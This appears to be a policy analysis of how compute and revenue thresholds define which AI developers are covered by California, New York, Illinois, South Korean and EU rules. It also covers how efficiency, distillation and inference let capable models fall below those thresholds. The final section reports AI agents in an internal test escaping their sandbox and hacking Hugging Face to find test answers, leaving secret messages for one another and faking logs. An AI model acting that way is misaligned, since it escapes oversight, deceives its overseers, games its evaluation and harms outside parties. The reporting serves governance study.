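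Outsiders also need to be able to check who is covered. They can repeat a test on a released model but can rarely confirm a compute figure. The group pointed to an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and few appeared to comply.

The group advised against thresholds based on training compute alone and thought compute might work best as a first filter, which is also Heim and Koessler's position. Its reasons included better algorithms, the growing use of computation after training, and the difficulty of accounting for distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Public commenters on the draft disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth having, but everyone who addressed them acknowledged significant flaws.

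The group also warned against ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company, had built very influential models, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were small by some measures, such as headcount. A size test could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The group wanted legislators to be able to change both the measure they chose and its numerical cutoff. The Assembly committee quoted this recommendation when it explained the next bill.

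### SB 53 and the meaning of "frontier model"

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This definition keeps the federal order's compute threshold but drops its requirements about parameters and performance on dangerous tasks, so the law applies without anyone having to show that a model has a particular capability.

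California's law describes the danger in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These closely match the examples in the federal order, except that California's law specifies that it is the model that evades control, which the order left unclear.

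The legislators considered AGI. The committee's September analysis describes a race to build it and cites predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that it could arrive within years. The analysis also calls such milestones vaguely defined, and the bill does not mention them. It describes FLOP as operations per second, which would make 10^26 a speed, but the bill correctly uses the total number of operations.

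That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold during the second stage. California's definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European guidelines count when the data is private.

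The definition is harder to apply when two companies share the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model is above the threshold, but the law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Neither company has used that much itself, so on this reading the frontier model has no frontier developer.

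Under the other reading, the second company's total includes the first company's operations. A hobbyist who slightly adjusted a published model trained with more than 10^26 operations might then become a frontier developer too. SB 1047 had addressed the hobbyist's case by setting a separate limit for fine-tuning. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them. New York took the relevant wording almost unchanged from California.

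### The revenue test and the yearly review

SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

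A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that most of the law's requirements depend on both tests. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

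The version of the bill that the committee analysed in July 2025 defined a large developer by compute alone. The committee proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups, and by September legislators had raised it to $500 million. They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

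A less conspicuous amendment limited the main duties to models above 10^26. Under the July version, a developer that had crossed the threshold once would have had to publish reports on its other new foundation models, regardless of how much compute they used. The final law requires reports only on frontier models. The whistleblower protections are still broader and cover warnings about catastrophic risk from any foundation model. They therefore protect an employee who assesses safety at a frontier developer and reports a dangerous model below the threshold, even though the company has no duty to publish anything about that model.

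Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, and only the legislature can adopt them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can easily tell early on that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this, both practical concerns the working group had raised. According to the committee, the department may also recommend criteria based on capabilities.

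This arrangement answers Senator Cruz's objection to the federal order, that an official could extend the duties to many more companies without a vote. It also makes the threshold harder to change quickly, since a bill can take a year or fail. Even in the July version, the Attorney General could not add developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier. If he found that such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to propose a solution to the legislature. The final law replaced this duty with a finding that they may pose significant risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, still treats which companies to cover as California's decision.

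### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own legislation. The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered models distilled from these if their own compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier print of the bill, *S. 6953--A*, defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

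The $5 million threshold for distilled models was much lower than the 10^26 operations required for other models. At $70 million to $250 million per 10^26 operations, $5 million buys between 2 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 operations, which is between a fiftieth and a fourteenth as much compute. The lower threshold was an attempt to address a weakness of operation counts, since distillation can transfer abilities that took far more compute to produce.

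The clause would still have missed some distillers, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. It would have covered a large laboratory's small models but not a newcomer that copied a rival's model for $10 million. A regulator would also have had to find out where a model's training data came from, and a company that had copied without permission would be unlikely to disclose that.

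Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it. In her memorandum, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's definitions and removed the cost test, the distillation clause, the annual audit and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

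The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting a critical safety incident, at 72 hours rather than 15 days. It also requires large frontier developers to file a statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it at least every two years and help pay for the office that oversees them. The office will publish a list of the companies that file, which makes missing companies easier to notice and partly addresses the working group's worry about firms that quietly decide a law does not cover them. However, the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

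Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as largely modelled on the other two laws, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The law also uses the $500 million revenue test, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027.

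| Law | Compute | Revenue or cost | Distilled models | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | over 10^26 | $500 million revenue for most duties | covered only if over 10^26 themselves | risk framework, model reports, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | over 10^26 | $100 million per model, and $100 million in total | covered if their compute cost over $5 million | safety protocol, annual audit, ban on unreasonably risky releases |
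| New York, RAISE Act as amended | over 10^26 | $500 million revenue for most duties | covered only if over 10^26 themselves | as California, plus ownership statement and fees |
| Illinois, SB 315 | over 10^26 | $500 million revenue for most duties | no separate rule in law firms' summaries | as amended New York law, plus annual audit from 2028 |

The main new requirement in Illinois is the audit. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. They will judge whether a company has substantially complied with the law, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.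 An audit can reveal that a company does not follow its own safety framework, but it does not address dangerous models from developers the law doesn't cover.

California, New York and Illinois agree on which companies their laws cover but differ on audits, deadlines and fees. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state rules, which is a fair description of those differences. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But all three laws use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so if that number is wrong, they will miss the same models.

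### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems exceed a threshold of cumulative training compute. A decree, which the government can change without a new statute, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The decree also limits the duties to systems that are highly advanced and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

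A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. When the law took effect, officials reportedly knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met all the conditions.

South Korea's rule applies only to systems that cross the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and also meet other conditions. A large system can therefore fall outside the rule if it is harmless. Dangerous systems below the threshold are also excluded, whereas the European rule lets officials designate models that fall below its threshold.

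South Korea does, however, regulate some smaller systems by their use. The Act has a category of "high-impact" AI for areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, with no compute threshold. This comes close to what Newsom thought SB 1047 lacked. It would help with a small model that makes poor medical decisions, but not with one that helps a criminal make a weapon, because that use falls outside the areas the category covers.

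The maximum fine under the Act is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The safety duties apply regardless of a company's revenue, but foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they exceed certain levels of revenue or users.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

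A revenue test can place different duties on companies that use the same amount of compute. Suppose two companies each train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the models are equally capable and equally dangerous. One company had revenue of $2 billion last year and the other $200 million. In California, the first must publish and follow a risk framework, while the second only has to publish some basic facts. This difference rests on the assumption that the richer company can better afford to comply.

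The most demanding duties apply only to companies that meet both tests, so the revenue test can only exempt companies. A company with revenue of $10 billion has no duties under SB 53 if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. This avoids one problem the working group had described, because a supermarket chain does not become a frontier developer by experimenting with small models. But the revenue test cannot extend the duties to developers whose capable models fall below the compute threshold.

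Revenue is also a poor guide to what a young company can build. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company in that position could afford to cross the compute threshold several times over and still count as small under a revenue test, but a test based on spending would include it.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed such a test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which Carnegie published in June 2025. They argued that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, and should be triggered by a feature of the company, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Governments already regulate some industries this way. American law, for instance, places banks with at least $250 billion in assets under closer supervision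 without first determining which of their loans are dangerous.

They argue partly that many risks come from how a company works rather than from any single model. Poor security can expose all its models to theft, and a company may use a powerful system internally for months before it sells anything. Compute thresholds also became less informative once models could improve by reasoning for longer, because that computation is not part of training. A company's total spending covers more of this activity. By Denain and Wu's estimates, a rule based on one model's final training run leaves out most of a developer's research compute.

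The state laws already do some of this. California's frameworks must cover a company's security, internal governance and internal use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would change the trigger, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by keeping each model just under 10^26 operations. Regulators would also have a short, fairly stable list of companies to watch. They could check some of the spending against financial accounts, although companies would argue about what counts as AI research.

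Thresholds based on a developer's revenue or spending would miss a dangerous model from a small company that might have found a more efficient method, specialised in biology, or distilled a rival's model. Defenders usually argue that new abilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend most, so supervising those companies gives governments some warning before others catch up. This argument is reasonable for abilities that require great scale. It is much less reassuring if other companies are only months behind, or if they publish their models' weights, which criminals can download regardless of what the developer earned or spent.

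New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a Chinese company that offered a large enough model there could fall under it. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States. South Korea's requirement for a local representative would help with a foreign company that wants to sell its services openly, but not with one that only posts a model online.

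## Capable models trained with less compute than the threshold

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model about as good as the leading American ones of the time. Its training compute was below both the American threshold of 10^26 operations and the European one of 10^25. Two years later, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 were below the American threshold too. Developers can produce a capable model without reaching a threshold by finding more efficient methods, copying abilities from stronger models, improving a model with little extra compute after pre-training, or letting it compute for longer when it answers.

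### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

V3 is a mixture of experts. DeepSeek (2024) reported that 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for each token, and that the company pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. The chip time supports the estimate. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At the estimated total, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, somewhat less than Meta got from the similar H100. The survey puts the cost at about $5.5 million, excluding DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments.

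The formula counts only active parameters because inactive ones are not used in the computation. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold.

*LLMs4All* (2025), another survey, reports that V3 did better on benchmarks than Llama 3.1 and about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 405B had taken more than eleven times as much compute to train as V3. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through problems before answering. R1 matched the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this approach four months earlier. To reach 10^25 FLOP in total, DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute turning V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3, far more than early reasoning models needed for this step.

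A compute threshold is only supposed to pick out models that should be tested for dangerous capabilities, and V3 and R1 clearly should have been. This holds even though matching GPT-4o on benchmarks does not show that V3 was equally good at dangerous tasks. Under the EU's rules, providers of models like these have systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates the models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

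DeepSeek had caught up with the leaders, but Anthropic made a disclosure about models that were in the lead. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that people overestimate the compute needed to train Claude models. He said that most of those released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less.

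IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. He accepted that the disclosure would help competitors but thought the question too important for secrecy. Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs.

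He gave no totals for individual models, and "most" would still be accurate if the strongest ones were above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a comment on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had earlier guessed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5 in *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, so the model could be above the threshold even if his guess was much too high. According to a clarification reported in the thread, Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, so the company did not get below 10^26 by leaving out the later stages of training.

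Nobody outside Anthropic can check the disclosure, and it makes the company look efficient, but it does fit an earlier statement. In March 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $70 million to $250 million per 10^26 FLOP, $30 million buys between 1.2 × 10^25 and 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but many of them apparently stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

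Regulators would not have gotten the same information from outside estimates. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. After the disclosure, he considered a figure about a quarter as large, which is below it.

### Algorithmic efficiency

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, a model that once took C₀ operations takes this many after t years:

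C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Suppose that r is 3. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24, three years later. A developer could reach it with less than half the European threshold. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
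| 5-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

A threefold annual gain from better algorithms was a reasonable assumption at the start of 2025. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cited an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold a year. That decline reflected cheaper computing as well as better algorithms, so algorithms alone accounted for somewhat less.

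More recent evidence suggests that the rate may have risen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is only an indirect measure of efficiency, because larger training runs also reduce loss. But a staff member at METR, which published the analysis, thought that gains in compute efficiency were a very large part of the acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A 2026 forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress.

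A regulator who relied on the gradual change that Heim and Koessler expected would have trouble with a year like 2026.

A yearly average also hides large differences between developers. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and did better with less than an eleventh of the compute. At a threefold yearly gain, the compute needed should have fallen by a factor of only 1.6 in that time. Much of the difference probably came from V3's design. Nesov's post cites a result that a mixture of experts with eight times as many total as active parameters performs as well as an ordinary model trained with about three times the compute, and that a ratio of thirty raises this to about six times. V3's ratio is 18, so its design may account for a factor of between three and six, which leaves a factor of two to four for better data and training methods. Because Meta had chosen a conventional design for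 Llama, the comparison shows the gap between two developers at about the same time rather than the pace of the whole field.

### Distillation

Distillation can take very little compute. Suppose that a strong model with 400 billion active parameters, the teacher, writes 5 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on them:

Writing the solutions: 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) = 4 × 10^21 FLOP

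Training the student: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) = 9 × 10^20 FLOP

Together they add about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to the student's pre-training compute, which is 1/20,000 of the 10^26 threshold. The teacher's training, which does not count towards the student's total, may have taken thousands of times that amount.

A company can do this with its own models. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, some of the Claude models below 10^26 owe part of their ability to a larger training run. Their low compute figures would then be less surprising, and weaker evidence of what a newcomer could achieve with the same compute. Anthropic has not confirmed Nesov's guess.

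Distillation has limits. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate how good they are. Below some size, a model probably can't have strong general abilities, however good its teacher is. Distillation from another model also requires someone to have already built a stronger model.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

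Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that training the first reasoning models with reinforcement learning added only about 1 percent to the training compute of the models they were based on. OpenAI then used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. If that increased reinforcement learning from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 10 percent, total training compute rose by only about 9 percent.

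*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that does not affect pretraining loss, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. The scaling laws that lawmakers relied on relate compute to loss, so they do not account for this kind of improvement.

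This gap in the count is probably shrinking. A chart from xAI suggested that the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4 (July 2025). Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10). California and the EU count reinforcement learning, so large increases in it now add substantially to the legal total. A rule that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would miss about half of Grok 4's compute.

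Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to use compute. He estimates from OpenAI's charts that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as letting the model use 100 times as much when it answers. Epoch AI considers the evidence thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis of an important chart, there were few data points, and better training algorithms have since produced steeper gains in smaller experiments.

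### Inference compute

Inference compute is the compute a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model can work through a problem in thousands of words before it replies, or produce many answers and choose the best one. In several tests that Ord examined, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised a model's score from about 20 to about 80 percent without adding to its training compute.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is an especially clear example of how extra computation after training can make a model more capable. Its neural network could choose a move immediately or guide a search through thousands of possible continuations. The search raised its rating from 3,055, about the level of a human professional, to 5,185, far above any human's.

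For language models, Ord gives a rule of thumb that converts extra inference into an equivalent amount of training. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

log₁₀(equivalent compute) = log₁₀(training compute) + 0.7 × log₁₀(increase in inference)

Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and using 10,000 times as much inference as usual might perform like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP, since the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V3 would need about five times as much inference to match a model at the European threshold, and about 130 times as much to match one at the American threshold. The second figure is very uncertain because Ord's range for the exchange rate (0.7 in the formula) is 0.5 to 1, so the increase could be anywhere between 30 and 930 times.

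That much inference costs very little for a single task. V3 performs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to generate a token, so a billion tokens take 7.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/44,000 of its training compute. At the training run's price per operation, this would be about $120 of chip time, although chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text. Someone who wants help with one attack can afford that, even though a company with millions of customers cannot spend as much on every question.

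Extra inference helps most with long tasks and tasks where the model can check its answers, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking often has both features. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes an agent that improves on its underlying model because the software around the model helps it recognise vulnerabilities, and more inference lets it scan many databases and try many exploits. The paper also argues that extra inference narrows the gap between open and closed models, so criminals may use open models to avoid the safeguards on closed ones.

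### What Ord concludes about thresholds

In early 2025 Ord thought that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. In his revised paper that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he concludes more moderately that inference "complicates" thresholds but does not necessarily mean governments should abandon them. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute. Methods for using more inference also tend to plateau, after which further computation hardly helps.

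The revision seems right about who will be ahead. It is less reassuring about danger, because an attacker only needs a system good enough for the attack. Ord makes a similar point about chemical and biological weapons, since more models become good enough when users can make up for a smaller training run with more inference. The plateaus are also moving, as OpenAI demonstrated a version of o3 that used 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

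Epoch AI estimates that the price of the inference needed to reach a fixed level of ability also falls by a factor of five to ten each year. For example, scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, took one OpenAI model 43 million tokens in April 2025 and a newer one about 5 million that December. The cost fell about threefold over those eight months. At the tenfold yearly rate, an attack that needs $50,000 of inference today might need only $500 in two years.

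Adding inference to the legal total would be difficult because a developer cannot know before release how much computation each user will spend, and may never find out for an open-weight model. Whether the same model exceeded the threshold would also vary from user to user. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. This would have covered R1, but regulators would have to decide which models qualify, and by now most leading models probably would.

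A simpler remedy is to test models with plenty of inference compute. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to take inference into account. Testing this way improves evaluations of the models that the threshold selects, but doesn't help with those it misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds a similar view emerging in the research literature, that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening but are not enough to regulate AI on their own.

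Inference can also become part of training. A developer can let a model reason for a long time, train a new version to give the same answers immediately, and repeat the process. This is distillation without a separate, stronger teacher. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and its final network could do without searching much of what earlier versions could do only by searching. In October 2025 Ord noted that he knew of no one who had been seen to do this successfully with language models, and he gave several reasons why it might stall. If it worked, a company could make rapid progress internally, so he favours requiring companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do.

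### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker raised many of these problems before o1, V3 or R1 existed. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* summarises her case for policymakers. Hooker worked for Cohere, which makes language models, and some of the efficient small models in her essay are Cohere's, but her main arguments do not depend on them.

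She first pointed out that no government had justified its threshold. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these problems appear far below 10^25 FLOP. Governments had set thresholds above nearly all existing models, so they were planning to devote scarce expertise to future models while existing ones caused harm. She wanted them to specify which future risks worried them, so that scientists could examine whether a threshold would help.

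Hooker then argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too fast for a fixed number. In two years, the best models with up to 13 billion parameters had improved from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent on a public leaderboard. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B. Her comparisons exaggerate the point somewhat because they use parameter counts, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon 180B had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute.

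Her argument about prediction is stronger. To justify a threshold scientifically, a government would need to know at what scale a dangerous ability appears. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than a hundred models, and small errors grow when the results are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Code generation has improved quite predictably with compute, but many other abilities have not. A law meant to last requires a longer extrapolation than a developer needs to plan its next model.

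Hooker also thought the laws had not defined well enough how to count compute. Developers may combine several separately trained models, and an agent may call on other models and tools. Each part could be below the threshold while the whole system is very capable. Models that serve many languages need more compute to reach the same performance in each, so a single threshold is stricter for them. The EU's 2025 guidelines have since settled several questions about fine-tuning and synthetic data, but a compute total for one model still does not describe a system made of several models.

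She proposes replacing the fixed number with a yearly ranking of models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern the government, and examining the top 5 to 10 percent. Her index would very probably have selected V3, R1 and the leading Claude models. But like other capability tests, it comes too late to protect a model during training, and because the threshold is relative, older models drop out as better ones appear.

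### How the replies hold up

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had neglected the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed existing laws. Defenders of thresholds usually add that new abilities appear first in the largest training runs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models.

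V3 and R1 partly support this, since they matched abilities that American companies had demonstrated months earlier. But the American threshold would not have given a warning about reasoning models either. Ord cites an estimate of about 10^25 FLOP for o3's pre-training, and thought OpenAI's deep research system, which used o3, might outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP. An important new ability had therefore appeared first in models that were large for their time but well below the American threshold.

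Anthropic's disclosure is harder to reconcile with the reply, because some of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier. A single company's largest model may still be its best, but compute is a weaker guide to capability when comparing models from different companies. Ord notes that Grok 4 used roughly 10^26 FLOP for post-training alone without a clear improvement in performance.

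Compute still matters even when training methods improve. On the forum thread, backslashN worried that Anthropic's figures undermine proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replied that whether they do depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the newest methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. That is a substantial obstacle for a small group, though a temporary one if efficiency keeps improving.

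Even if an ability appears first in a larger closed model, governments may have only months to prepare before an open-weight model has it too. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an August 2026 newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, describes a team that wanted a security review of its own software. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused or stopped early, so the team used the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 and made progress. The team's purpose was defensive, but attackers can download the same models.

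The second reply is that governments can update their thresholds. Suppose the United States had lowered its 10^26 threshold by a factor of three each year from October 2023. When V3 appeared, the threshold would have been about 2.8 × 10^25, still more than eight times V3's compute. It would have fallen to about 3.4 × 10^24 by December 2026, roughly what V3 had used two years earlier. An automatic adjustment based on the average rate would therefore lower the threshold too late to cover models from the most efficient developers. It would have worked better for the Claude models, many of which were apparently trained with between 10^25 and 10^26.

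Any threshold low enough to include V3 would also have included much weaker models such as Falcon 180B, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2023, slightly more than V3. Regulators also need current figures to update a threshold sensibly, and Anthropic's became public only because the company decided to release them. Outsiders can count an open-weight model's parameters, but they usually have to trust the developer about the number of training tokens.

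The last reply is that a first filter does not have to be exact. Unnecessary paperwork for Falcon would have been acceptable if the threshold had also covered V3, but both actual thresholds were too high to cover V3. The reply therefore supports a low threshold with light duties, plus a power like the EU's to designate models below it. Officials would have to designate open-weight models before many people had downloaded them.

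## The Hugging Face breach and California's reporting law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. California's SB 53, which had been in force for six months, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but officials concluded that this duty did not apply to the breach. The reason appears to be the law's definition of an incident rather than its compute threshold of 10^26 operations, although many capable models fall below that threshold.

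### The breach and the outside review

To measure how good its agents were at hacking, OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and others on a more capable, unreleased model. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

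The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an outside review. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, summarises the findings. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

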